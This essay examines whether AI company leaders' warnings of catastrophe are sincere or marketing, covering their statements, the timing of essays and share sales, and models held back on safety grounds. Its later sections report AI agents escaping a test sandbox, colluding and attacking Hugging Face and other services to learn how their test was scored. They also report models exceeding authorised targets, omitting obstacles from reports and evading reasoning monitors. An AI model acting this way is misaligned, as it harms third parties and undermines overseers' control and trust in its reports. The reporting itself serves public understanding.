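Dario Amodei was discussing AI catastrophe by May 2011, three years before he began working in AI. He joined a phone call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated whether the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was doing anything useful about dangerous AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei wondered whether that picture was "completely off". He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and trying to defuse it might set it off.

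Amodei was still sceptical on 27 October 2013, when he was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and met Eliezer Yudkowsky and others to argue about MIRI's strategy. According to the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers everything with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He argued that it would need a detailed model of people to make them smile, so he found it odd that its makers would give it such a brittle goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works. MIRI (2014) recorded in its summary that he found the smiley-face class of failure implausible.

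In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander cited this meeting on Astral Codex Ten to defend the AI companies, writing that their leaders gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". This overstates Amodei's early warnings, because in 2011 and 2013 he was mostly telling people more frightened than he was why they might be wrong. But he took the subject seriously when he had no AI product, employer or investors, which is hard to explain as advertising.

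### Before there was a product

Elon Musk and Sam Altman fit Alexander's description better. In 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to summoning a demon and said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that "great companies" would come along first. (He may have been joking.)

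Altman's blog post also asked governments to regulate the technology. He wrote that the rules would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because much would depend on the first superhuman system. Whatever he intended, this was already an argument for starting a company like OpenAI.

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. A year later, Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful general AI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He called this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and rejected MIRI's view that it was the default. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make such systems safe would become clear as they came closer to being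 built. He compared his safety work to installing a fire alarm, and said he was not trying to slow AI down.

That same month, the blogger jefftk (2017) reported in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research would also help with present-day problems. Both accounts describe a worried researcher who expected ordinary engineering to deal with most of the danger.

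OpenAI was then a non-profit with about 55 staff, and Amodei told Wiblin that he had no interest in getting rich from general AI. OpenAI had nothing to sell, but it could still gain from talk of danger because it depended on donations, chiefly from Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, and needed researchers. The interview's web page included a notice that OpenAI was hiring for its safety team, with an invitation to get in touch. The early statements are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the leaders invented the danger to sell chatbots, but weaker evidence against the idea that talk of danger helped them build their organisations.

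### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On a podcast in 2023, Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". That May he told a Senate subcommittee, more mildly, that the technology could go "quite wrong", and asked for federal licensing. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes the two warnings together. The one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also came out in May. In July Amodei warned senators that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two or three years.

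Altman soon changed his tone. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), Garrison Lovely notes that Altman's September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", did not mention extinction. The only drawback Altman specified was disruption to the labour market. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring companies to get government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of what each developer says about extreme risks.

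Amodei published an optimistic essay of his own, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024. The 14,000-word essay described how good the world could be if AI went well, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. Unlike Altman, he also kept warning of the dangers. In 2025 he spoke of misuse and runaway systems that could threaten millions of lives, and said AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

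Amodei followed with a much darker essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", on 26 January 2026. Axios received the 38-page essay in advance and, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), presented it as a warning of "real danger" from superhuman intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more interesting than his warnings. Quartz thought the essay also worked as a "positioning statement" for Anthropic.

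By March the public argument was largely about jobs. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* grouped Amodei's job forecasts with remarks by Altman and by Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis firm Palantir. Karp said that AI would weaken the economic and political power of highly educated voters, and argued that national security made the disruption necessary. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described such talk as part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, the head of the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives see the warnings as an expression of genuine concern.

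The charge that these warnings are marketing fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. An employer who hears that AI could do half of all junior office work is hearing about a product it might buy. The same claim may frighten workers, but they usually don't choose the software.

Cyberattacks also became a larger theme during 2026, especially after Anthropic held back its Mythos model. Meanwhile, Amodei turned to the slowness of government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was online by June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

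### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

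This forecast is far less dramatic than a forecast of extinction, and it is easier to check. By September 2027, outside testers should be able to tell whether the newest models can take over large simulated networks. An executive who was bluffing would have been safer making a vaguer claim with a later date.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
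2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm the result. He said it did not mean halting training.

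This was a large change from 2017, when Amodei was not trying to slow anything down. He explained that a pause would have made little sense even in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic's competitive position had also changed. It released its first Claude model in 2023, and by September 2026 it was arguably ahead of OpenAI. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Either the growing danger or Anthropic's growing stake in a slowdown could explain why he changed his mind at about this time.

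Amodei's rivals responded favorably. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not endorse any particular policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support.

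These replies count against reading the essay as an advertisement for Claude, since a competitor would normally dispute one. The rivals may have shared Amodei's worry, or the essay may have advertised frontier AI in general, which could have benefited them all. Agreeing also committed them to little, except for Altman, who made a promise about evaluators that the public could hold him to.

Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto reports both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and mentions that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. He took Amodei at his word because he thought the plan had weaknesses even if Amodei was sincere.

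Karpf (2026) believed Amodei was sincere, but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thought the plan for embedded evaluators was especially weak, because bank supervisors get their power from governments that impose them and can levy heavy fines, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its own evaluators. He also saw a problem with their pay. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people with a deep interest in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. The plan reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron.

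He also wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale doesn't prove that the worry was shallow, because someone who thinks a careful company has to stay at the front may conclude that it needs the money. The same reasoning could excuse almost any commercial decision, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn much from what Anthropic does.

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November, the month Anthropic listed its shares. He proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that with the right choices developers could make the risks of AI "very small".

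### Do the warnings follow the money?

If leaders use warnings to raise money or promote products, their alarming statements, but not their reassuring ones, should cluster around funding rounds and launches. The best-known statements compare with this prediction as follows.

| Date | Statement | Tone | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman's blog post | Alarmed | Ten months before OpenAI began |
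| July 2017 | Amodei's podcast interview | Concerned, with reservations | Non-profit with no product, hiring researchers |
| May 2023 | Altman at the Senate; the extinction sentence | Alarmed | Six months after ChatGPT's release |
| October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | Optimistic | Anthropic was raising money |
| January 2026 | "The Adolescence of Technology" | Alarmed | The month before Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
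| September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Alarmed | Ten days before a new model, with a share sale in preparation |
| November 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | Concerned, with reassurance | The month of the share sale |

The last three rows look suspicious. Anthropic launched September's new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the 22nd, according to Reuters. By the time the essay was published, Anthropic had also confidentially sent American regulators a draft prospectus.

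But a large AI company is nearly always about to launch or sell something. Suppose that it has six important launches, funding rounds or filings a year, at random times. (The figure is invented.) The chance that any one essay falls within 30 days of such an event is

1 − e^(−6 × 60/365) ≈ 0.63

All three essays would then fall that close to an event by chance about a quarter of the time, or nearly two thirds of the time if there were twelve events a year. Three close matches are therefore weak evidence of planning, and weaker still because people remember and write about the matches that look suspicious.

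Amodei's optimistic 2024 essay doesn't fit the pattern of leaders warning of catastrophe when their companies need money. He published it when Anthropic needed money, so defenders of the companies often cite it. But one case is weak evidence, particularly since an essay about curing diseases is also a good way to interest investors. If alarm and optimism both count as marketing whenever a company is raising money, the timing of leaders' statements can't be evidence against the marketing theory.

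Altman's record is stronger evidence against the marketing theory because it covers several years. His warnings were most alarming before he had a company and became much milder as OpenAI grew. If they had been reliably attracting customers and investors, he gave them up just when he had the most to sell. Lovely attributes the change to the pressure a growing company faces from investors, lawyers and, above all, the threat of regulation, though he allows that Altman may have changed his mind. A defender of the marketing theory could plausibly reply that warnings are useful to an unknown start-up but unnecessary for a famous one. That reply, however, gives up the claim that warnings of doom were still helping to sell ChatGPT in 2025.

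Timing is also a weak test because progress in AI can lead to both a launch and a warning. A laboratory that has just built a much stronger model has a new product to sell, and it may also have new reasons for fear. The September essay came two months after the Hugging Face attack and less than three weeks after an outside investigation of it. Coxon's resignation had already put AI safety in the news. Any of these events could explain the essay's date, even if the share sale played no part.

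A better test would start with every public statement by each leader, not just the famous ones. Readers who did not know the dates would rate how alarming each statement was, and a researcher would compare the ratings with the dates of launches and funding rounds, allowing for safety incidents in the same weeks. Without such a study, the chronology mainly rules out extreme versions of each theory. The leaders were already warning of danger before they had something to sell, and their statements changed as their companies grew.

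### Companies that do not warn

Few leaders of other large technology companies have warned of catastrophe, though they would have reason to if such warnings helped sell AI. In Obsolete, Lovely reviewed what the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies had said about extinction and found that Musk was the only current one who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the idea was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told an interviewer in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about general AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so a company could profit from the boom without warning of catastrophe.

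According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as Lovely recounts, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. This is one of the few accounts of how an executive privately expected the warnings to affect business, and Zuckerberg thought they would hurt it. In 2016 he publicly called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

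The Future of Life Institute's record of AI developers' statements up to mid-2025 shows a similar pattern. The institute campaigns on extreme risks and wants companies to talk about them, so its grading reflects its own priorities, but it quotes its evidence. It found that Anthropic warned of these risks regularly, OpenAI sometimes and Meta rarely. Musk warned of them, but his company xAI did not. DeepSeek said nothing, but we can infer little about sales from its silence, because Beijing had reportedly told it not to speak to the media without approval. The French developer Mistral, which the institute did not cover, has not made comparable warnings either.

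Google is the most revealing case because its leaders had an interest in the same models but spoke about them differently. Hassabis and Shane Legg regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Sundar Pichai, the parent company's chief executive, said in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. If that interest determined who gave warnings, Pichai should have sounded more like Hassabis. Hassabis and Legg had set out to build general AI before it was a business, which suggests that their convictions mattered more than their interest in the product. The contrast isn't perfect, since Pichai told CBS in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Microsoft's leaders were divided too, as its technology chief, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

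The silence of so many companies could still fit the marketing theory. Meta and Mistral built much of their reputation in AI on models that anyone can download. If they called those models potentially catastrophic, people would ask why they were giving them away. Meta also had an advertising business that regulators could damage. Nvidia wants every customer to build as fast as possible. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI's success, so it could gain from OpenAI's warnings without repeating them. Huge established firms also have less need to persuade investors that they matter.

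Each of these explanations makes sense, but together they narrow the claim that AI companies use doom as a sales method. It now covers only young laboratories that keep their models closed and need large sums from outside investors. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, perhaps because it was drawn up with them in mind. It fits xAI less well, since the warnings come from Musk himself and the company has raised money without repeating them. A comparison of about ten companies, which also differ in age, wealth and business model, cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of other factors.

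### Sincere founders and useful warnings

Alexander considered all versions of the marketing story "clearly false", and the early statements were the first of his three arguments against it. The second was that independent experts are just as worried, as are researchers who left the companies and gave up valuable shares. The third was that the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb".

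His best evidence is what Amodei wanted done about the danger. Astral Codex Ten quotes Amodei telling Wiblin in 2017 that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety, although he was not trying to slow AI down at the time. That year Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan closely resemble this idea, so he did not devise the approach to suit Anthropic's share sale. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept responding to the proposal by asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, at least one senior executive saw no commercial benefit in the proposal.

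Lovely also quotes an employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the founders' fear privately with nearly everyone relevant and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The source is anonymous and was speaking about colleagues, but the account agrees with Lovely's own reporting and with what most critics now concede.

Leaders' sincerity in 2015 doesn't show whether their warnings worked as marketing in 2026, because a belief can become more profitable to express over ten years even if it stays the same.

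The early worry among heads of AI companies is also unsurprising, because people who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely both to start AI companies and to think it could be immensely dangerous. Amodei, for example, has written that he left biology because he became convinced that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. This pattern supports the view that the founders are sincere, but it gives their agreement less weight, because people who thought AI would turn out to be ordinary mostly chose other work.

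The fear also helped the companies grow. Axios attributed to Amodei the usual argument that a careful company should build the most powerful AI before less careful ones do. Altman had hinted at the same argument eleven years earlier with his remark about good guys and bad guys. The argument gives engineers who accept it a moral reason to join the company, and investors a moral reason to fund it. It persuades only people who believe both that the technology is dangerous and that somebody will build it anyway.

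Amodei disputes part of this description. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" means setting an example that competitors feel obliged to copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. According to him, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

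This is unusually direct evidence that safety practices work as marketing, and are meant to, though it doesn't concern warnings of doom. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are still woefully inadequate, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices influenced them. Both Anthropic and its rivals may therefore overestimate how many people chose Anthropic for its safety practices.

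## Models held back and training paused on safety grounds

A company that keeps a finished model off the market gives up sales, but sometimes only a few. A developer with a mediocre model could announce that it was too dangerous to release and lose hardly any sales, while a developer with an excellent model would lose many. A delay is therefore poor evidence that a model is powerful unless outsiders test the model. It is better evidence that the developer is worried, provided that the model would have sold well and the developer had no other reason to wait.

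OpenAI and Anthropic have held back all or part of at least four models on safety grounds.

| Model | What the developer held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The full model, from February 2019 | OpenAI released it in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | All access except for vetted organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards in June 2026 |
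| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Its strongest cybersecurity abilities, from September 2026 | OpenAI began selling a version with those abilities blocked the same week |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole model, from late September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November 2026 |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a prompt with several passable paragraphs. OpenAI said people might use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse, so it published sample texts and a much smaller version, then released larger versions in stages. Outside researchers could examine each version as it appeared, but for nine months most had to rely on OpenAI's claims about the largest.

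The feared misuse did not appear at scale. Olson wrote in The Straits Times that nothing happened after the release except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building. The delay fits the marketing theory well, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and so lost no sales, and the delay drew a good deal of attention to the company.

One false alarm doesn't show that OpenAI was bluffing, though. If a company delays ten models that each have a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm, it will on average have delayed nine of them needlessly. But no one can credit OpenAI's delay with preventing much harm, since little happened after the full model became freely available. The delay also required too little sacrifice to show that OpenAI was worried.

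### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had far more to lose in April 2026, when it had paying customers and a much stronger model. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. The model had found some in several operating systems, and Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release. It allowed only a small group of vetted organisations, including Apple and Amazon, to use it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic worked with technology companies to repair important software before releasing the model more widely.

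BBC Future reported on 28 April that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, was among those who doubted Anthropic's claims. Scepticism was reasonable, because Anthropic had chosen the evidence and most of the people who could see the model. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos, which completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had never before seen a model complete such a network intrusion from start to finish.

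Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker who fails can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

The test is good evidence that Anthropic was not bluffing about what its model could do. It is weaker evidence that a public release would have been disastrous, because a simulated network may lack the alarms and staff of a real one. Mozilla supplied a more practical check by using Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release.

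These results also made the warning a better advertisement. A government test that confirms the danger also confirms the model's ability, and a buyer who discounts the company's boasts may well believe the test.

Landolt and colleagues offer a reason to restrict such a model that is unrelated to publicity. They describe a game in which a laboratory decides when attackers and defenders each get a new model, and the two sides then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. An attacker only has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

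A simplified version with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose that shipping a patch takes one round and that every other step succeeds with probability p in each round, so that it takes 1/p rounds on average. Then:

average time to ship a patch = 3/p + 1

average time to be ready to attack = 2/p

If p is 0.25 with the old model and 0.5 with the new one, the race goes as follows.

| Who has the new model | Patch ships after | Attack is ready after |
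|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Both sides | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Defenders only | 7 rounds | 8 rounds |

A better model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers still finish first if both have it. On average, defenders finish first only when they alone have the model, and even then they finish just one round before an attack is ready.

In the full model, Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is the best choice for both the defenders and the laboratory. But they define the laboratory's payoff as the defenders' welfare minus the cost of delay, so the model assumes that protecting defenders benefits the laboratory. They also took their estimates of the AI models' abilities from a panel of language models. The paper is a decent argument that a restriction like Glasswing can serve the public, but it doesn't show how the restriction affected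 Anthropic's profits.

The public waited two months, until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). By November Anthropic was using restrictions to distinguish two products built on the same underlying model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research requests, which an older Claude model answered instead. Organisations could apply for access to Mythos, and Claude Enterprise customers could use it through Anthropic's code-scanning service without joining the verification programme for cybersecurity.

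Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.2 partly on its skill at finding bugs. In the company's own test, the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, and Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, called it "astonishingly good". In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of much the same skill.

Anthropic also published figures that might discourage customers. It ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tests. Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1 per cent, but its output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which Anthropic admitted made its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

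Glasswing was a real but modest sacrifice for Anthropic. The company gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which outside tests suggest many customers would have wanted. In return, it gained a close working relationship with some of the world's largest technology companies. The sacrifice would be smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April, which outsiders cannot easily check. The episode is a strong signal of the model's abilities, because a weak model would have failed the institute's test, and a moderate signal of Anthropic's concern.

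### Astra, a danger and a selling point

OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

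OpenAI released Astra two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed the Critical rating and said that the company had strengthened its protections. The product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed among its achievements a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

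Within three days, OpenAI presented the same skill as a grave risk and as a reason to buy. This gives critics a very clear example of a warning that also serves as marketing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose the rating for publicity. Critics would also have been right to object if the company had published the score without mentioning the danger.

The limits on Astra did cost OpenAI something. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own defences. But most buyers want a model that can write software, fill in forms and analyse data, and OpenAI sold them one. The restriction is a weak signal of concern because it probably cost OpenAI far less than Glasswing cost Anthropic.

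The claim that Astra was unusually well behaved was harder to verify. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, The Next Web reported on 28 September. The tests were different, so both sets of figures may be accurate. But Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's own test and much worse in the government's, which is a good reason not to accept the "most aligned" claim on trust.

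### The update that OpenAI scrapped

Later in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Saying that a model can break into any computer makes it sound powerful, but OpenAI said that its model exceeded instructions and gave poor accounts of its work, which makes it sound unreliable.

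Customers waited until 17 November for the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for it. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault close to one of those that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 may still be much better behaved than GPT-6.1 was, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay fixed without the same figures for GPT-6.1.

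Of the four decisions, this one is the best evidence of concern about safety. OpenAI gave up selling an update while competing closely with Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 while customers were waiting, and the reason OpenAI gave was unflattering. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, which limited the lost sales. It also had a business reason to be careful, because after what had happened that summer, customers were unlikely to forgive another model that ignored its instructions.

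### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this the next day. The breach also reached four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

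METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored. Early accounts had said they were looking for its answers.

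In The Indian Express, the IIT Bombay scholar argued that describing the incident with terms such as "agents", "messages" and "message board" makes the software seem human, which exaggerates its ability and hides the real problem. He also complained that OpenAI had acknowledged the incident "much later". In fact, OpenAI did so five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the delay arose only because the company had taken about a week to notice that the attackers were its own.

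His point about language is partly right. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models had none of their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the sandbox. The incident can be described without the word "agent": OpenAI ran hacking software without its usual restrictions, in a sandbox that failed to contain it, and the software broke into other companies' systems. That description rightly places responsibility on the people who designed the test. Saying that the agents "went rogue" suggests that the software betrayed its owners, and it makes the containment failure sound like proof of how intelligent the software was.

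But the plainer version is no less alarming. Nobody at OpenAI told the software to attack Hugging Face, and it still found and used previously unknown flaws. METR could hardly have explained what happened without saying that the programs passed information to one another. The word "rogue" did not come only from people with something to sell, since journalists also used it, for example in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the safeguards the company added after the breach, does not use the word and refers to "unauthorized" actions instead.

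OpenAI's slowness to publicise the breach counts against the idea that it served as marketing. The victim announced it first, and others, including outside researchers and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, exposed several later incidents. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents related to OpenAI in two months. OpenAI apologised to Australia for breaches of government websites. It also admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, which did not make the agents look powerful. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

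Anthropic, Google and Meta reported incidents of their own after OpenAI did. The likely reasons are that the companies searched their records for a problem they had not looked for before, and that hiding break-ins from the victims would have been legally dangerous. A more cynical but less likely explanation is that no company wanted the public to think its models were too weak to escape.

OpenAI did eventually use the breach to promote its products. It said retrospective testing showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It had also built the test on which Astra scored so well in response to the breach, and it reported the result on the product page, beside the claims about speed and accuracy. The critics are right that a security failure ended up in an advertisement, but OpenAI was advertising Astra's obedience.

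OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of honesty because Hugging Face had already gone public. Keeping quiet would have been risky for any company in OpenAI's position, even one that cared little about safety.

### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

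OpenAI said that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. Its new system for monitoring models during training or tests with tools uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and this overhead continues after the pauses end. A laboratory with enough capacity for 120 units of such work could then do only 100, a cut of about 17 per cent.

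The second pause began in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

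METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, checked some of this work in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, and published the results on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

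The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped the whole company. OpenAI released a new model on 22 September, during the second pause. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

These were real sacrifices, but they don't tell us much about the companies' characters. An airline grounds its planes after a crash whether or not its executives are unusually conscientious, and a laboratory with no interest in human survival would still want to avoid lawsuits, criminal investigations and another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The pauses are better evidence that the danger is real, because it is hard to see why OpenAI would accept a lasting burden on its research to guard against something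 it had invented for publicity. However, they are evidence only about the danger of break-ins, which a company could try to prevent without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

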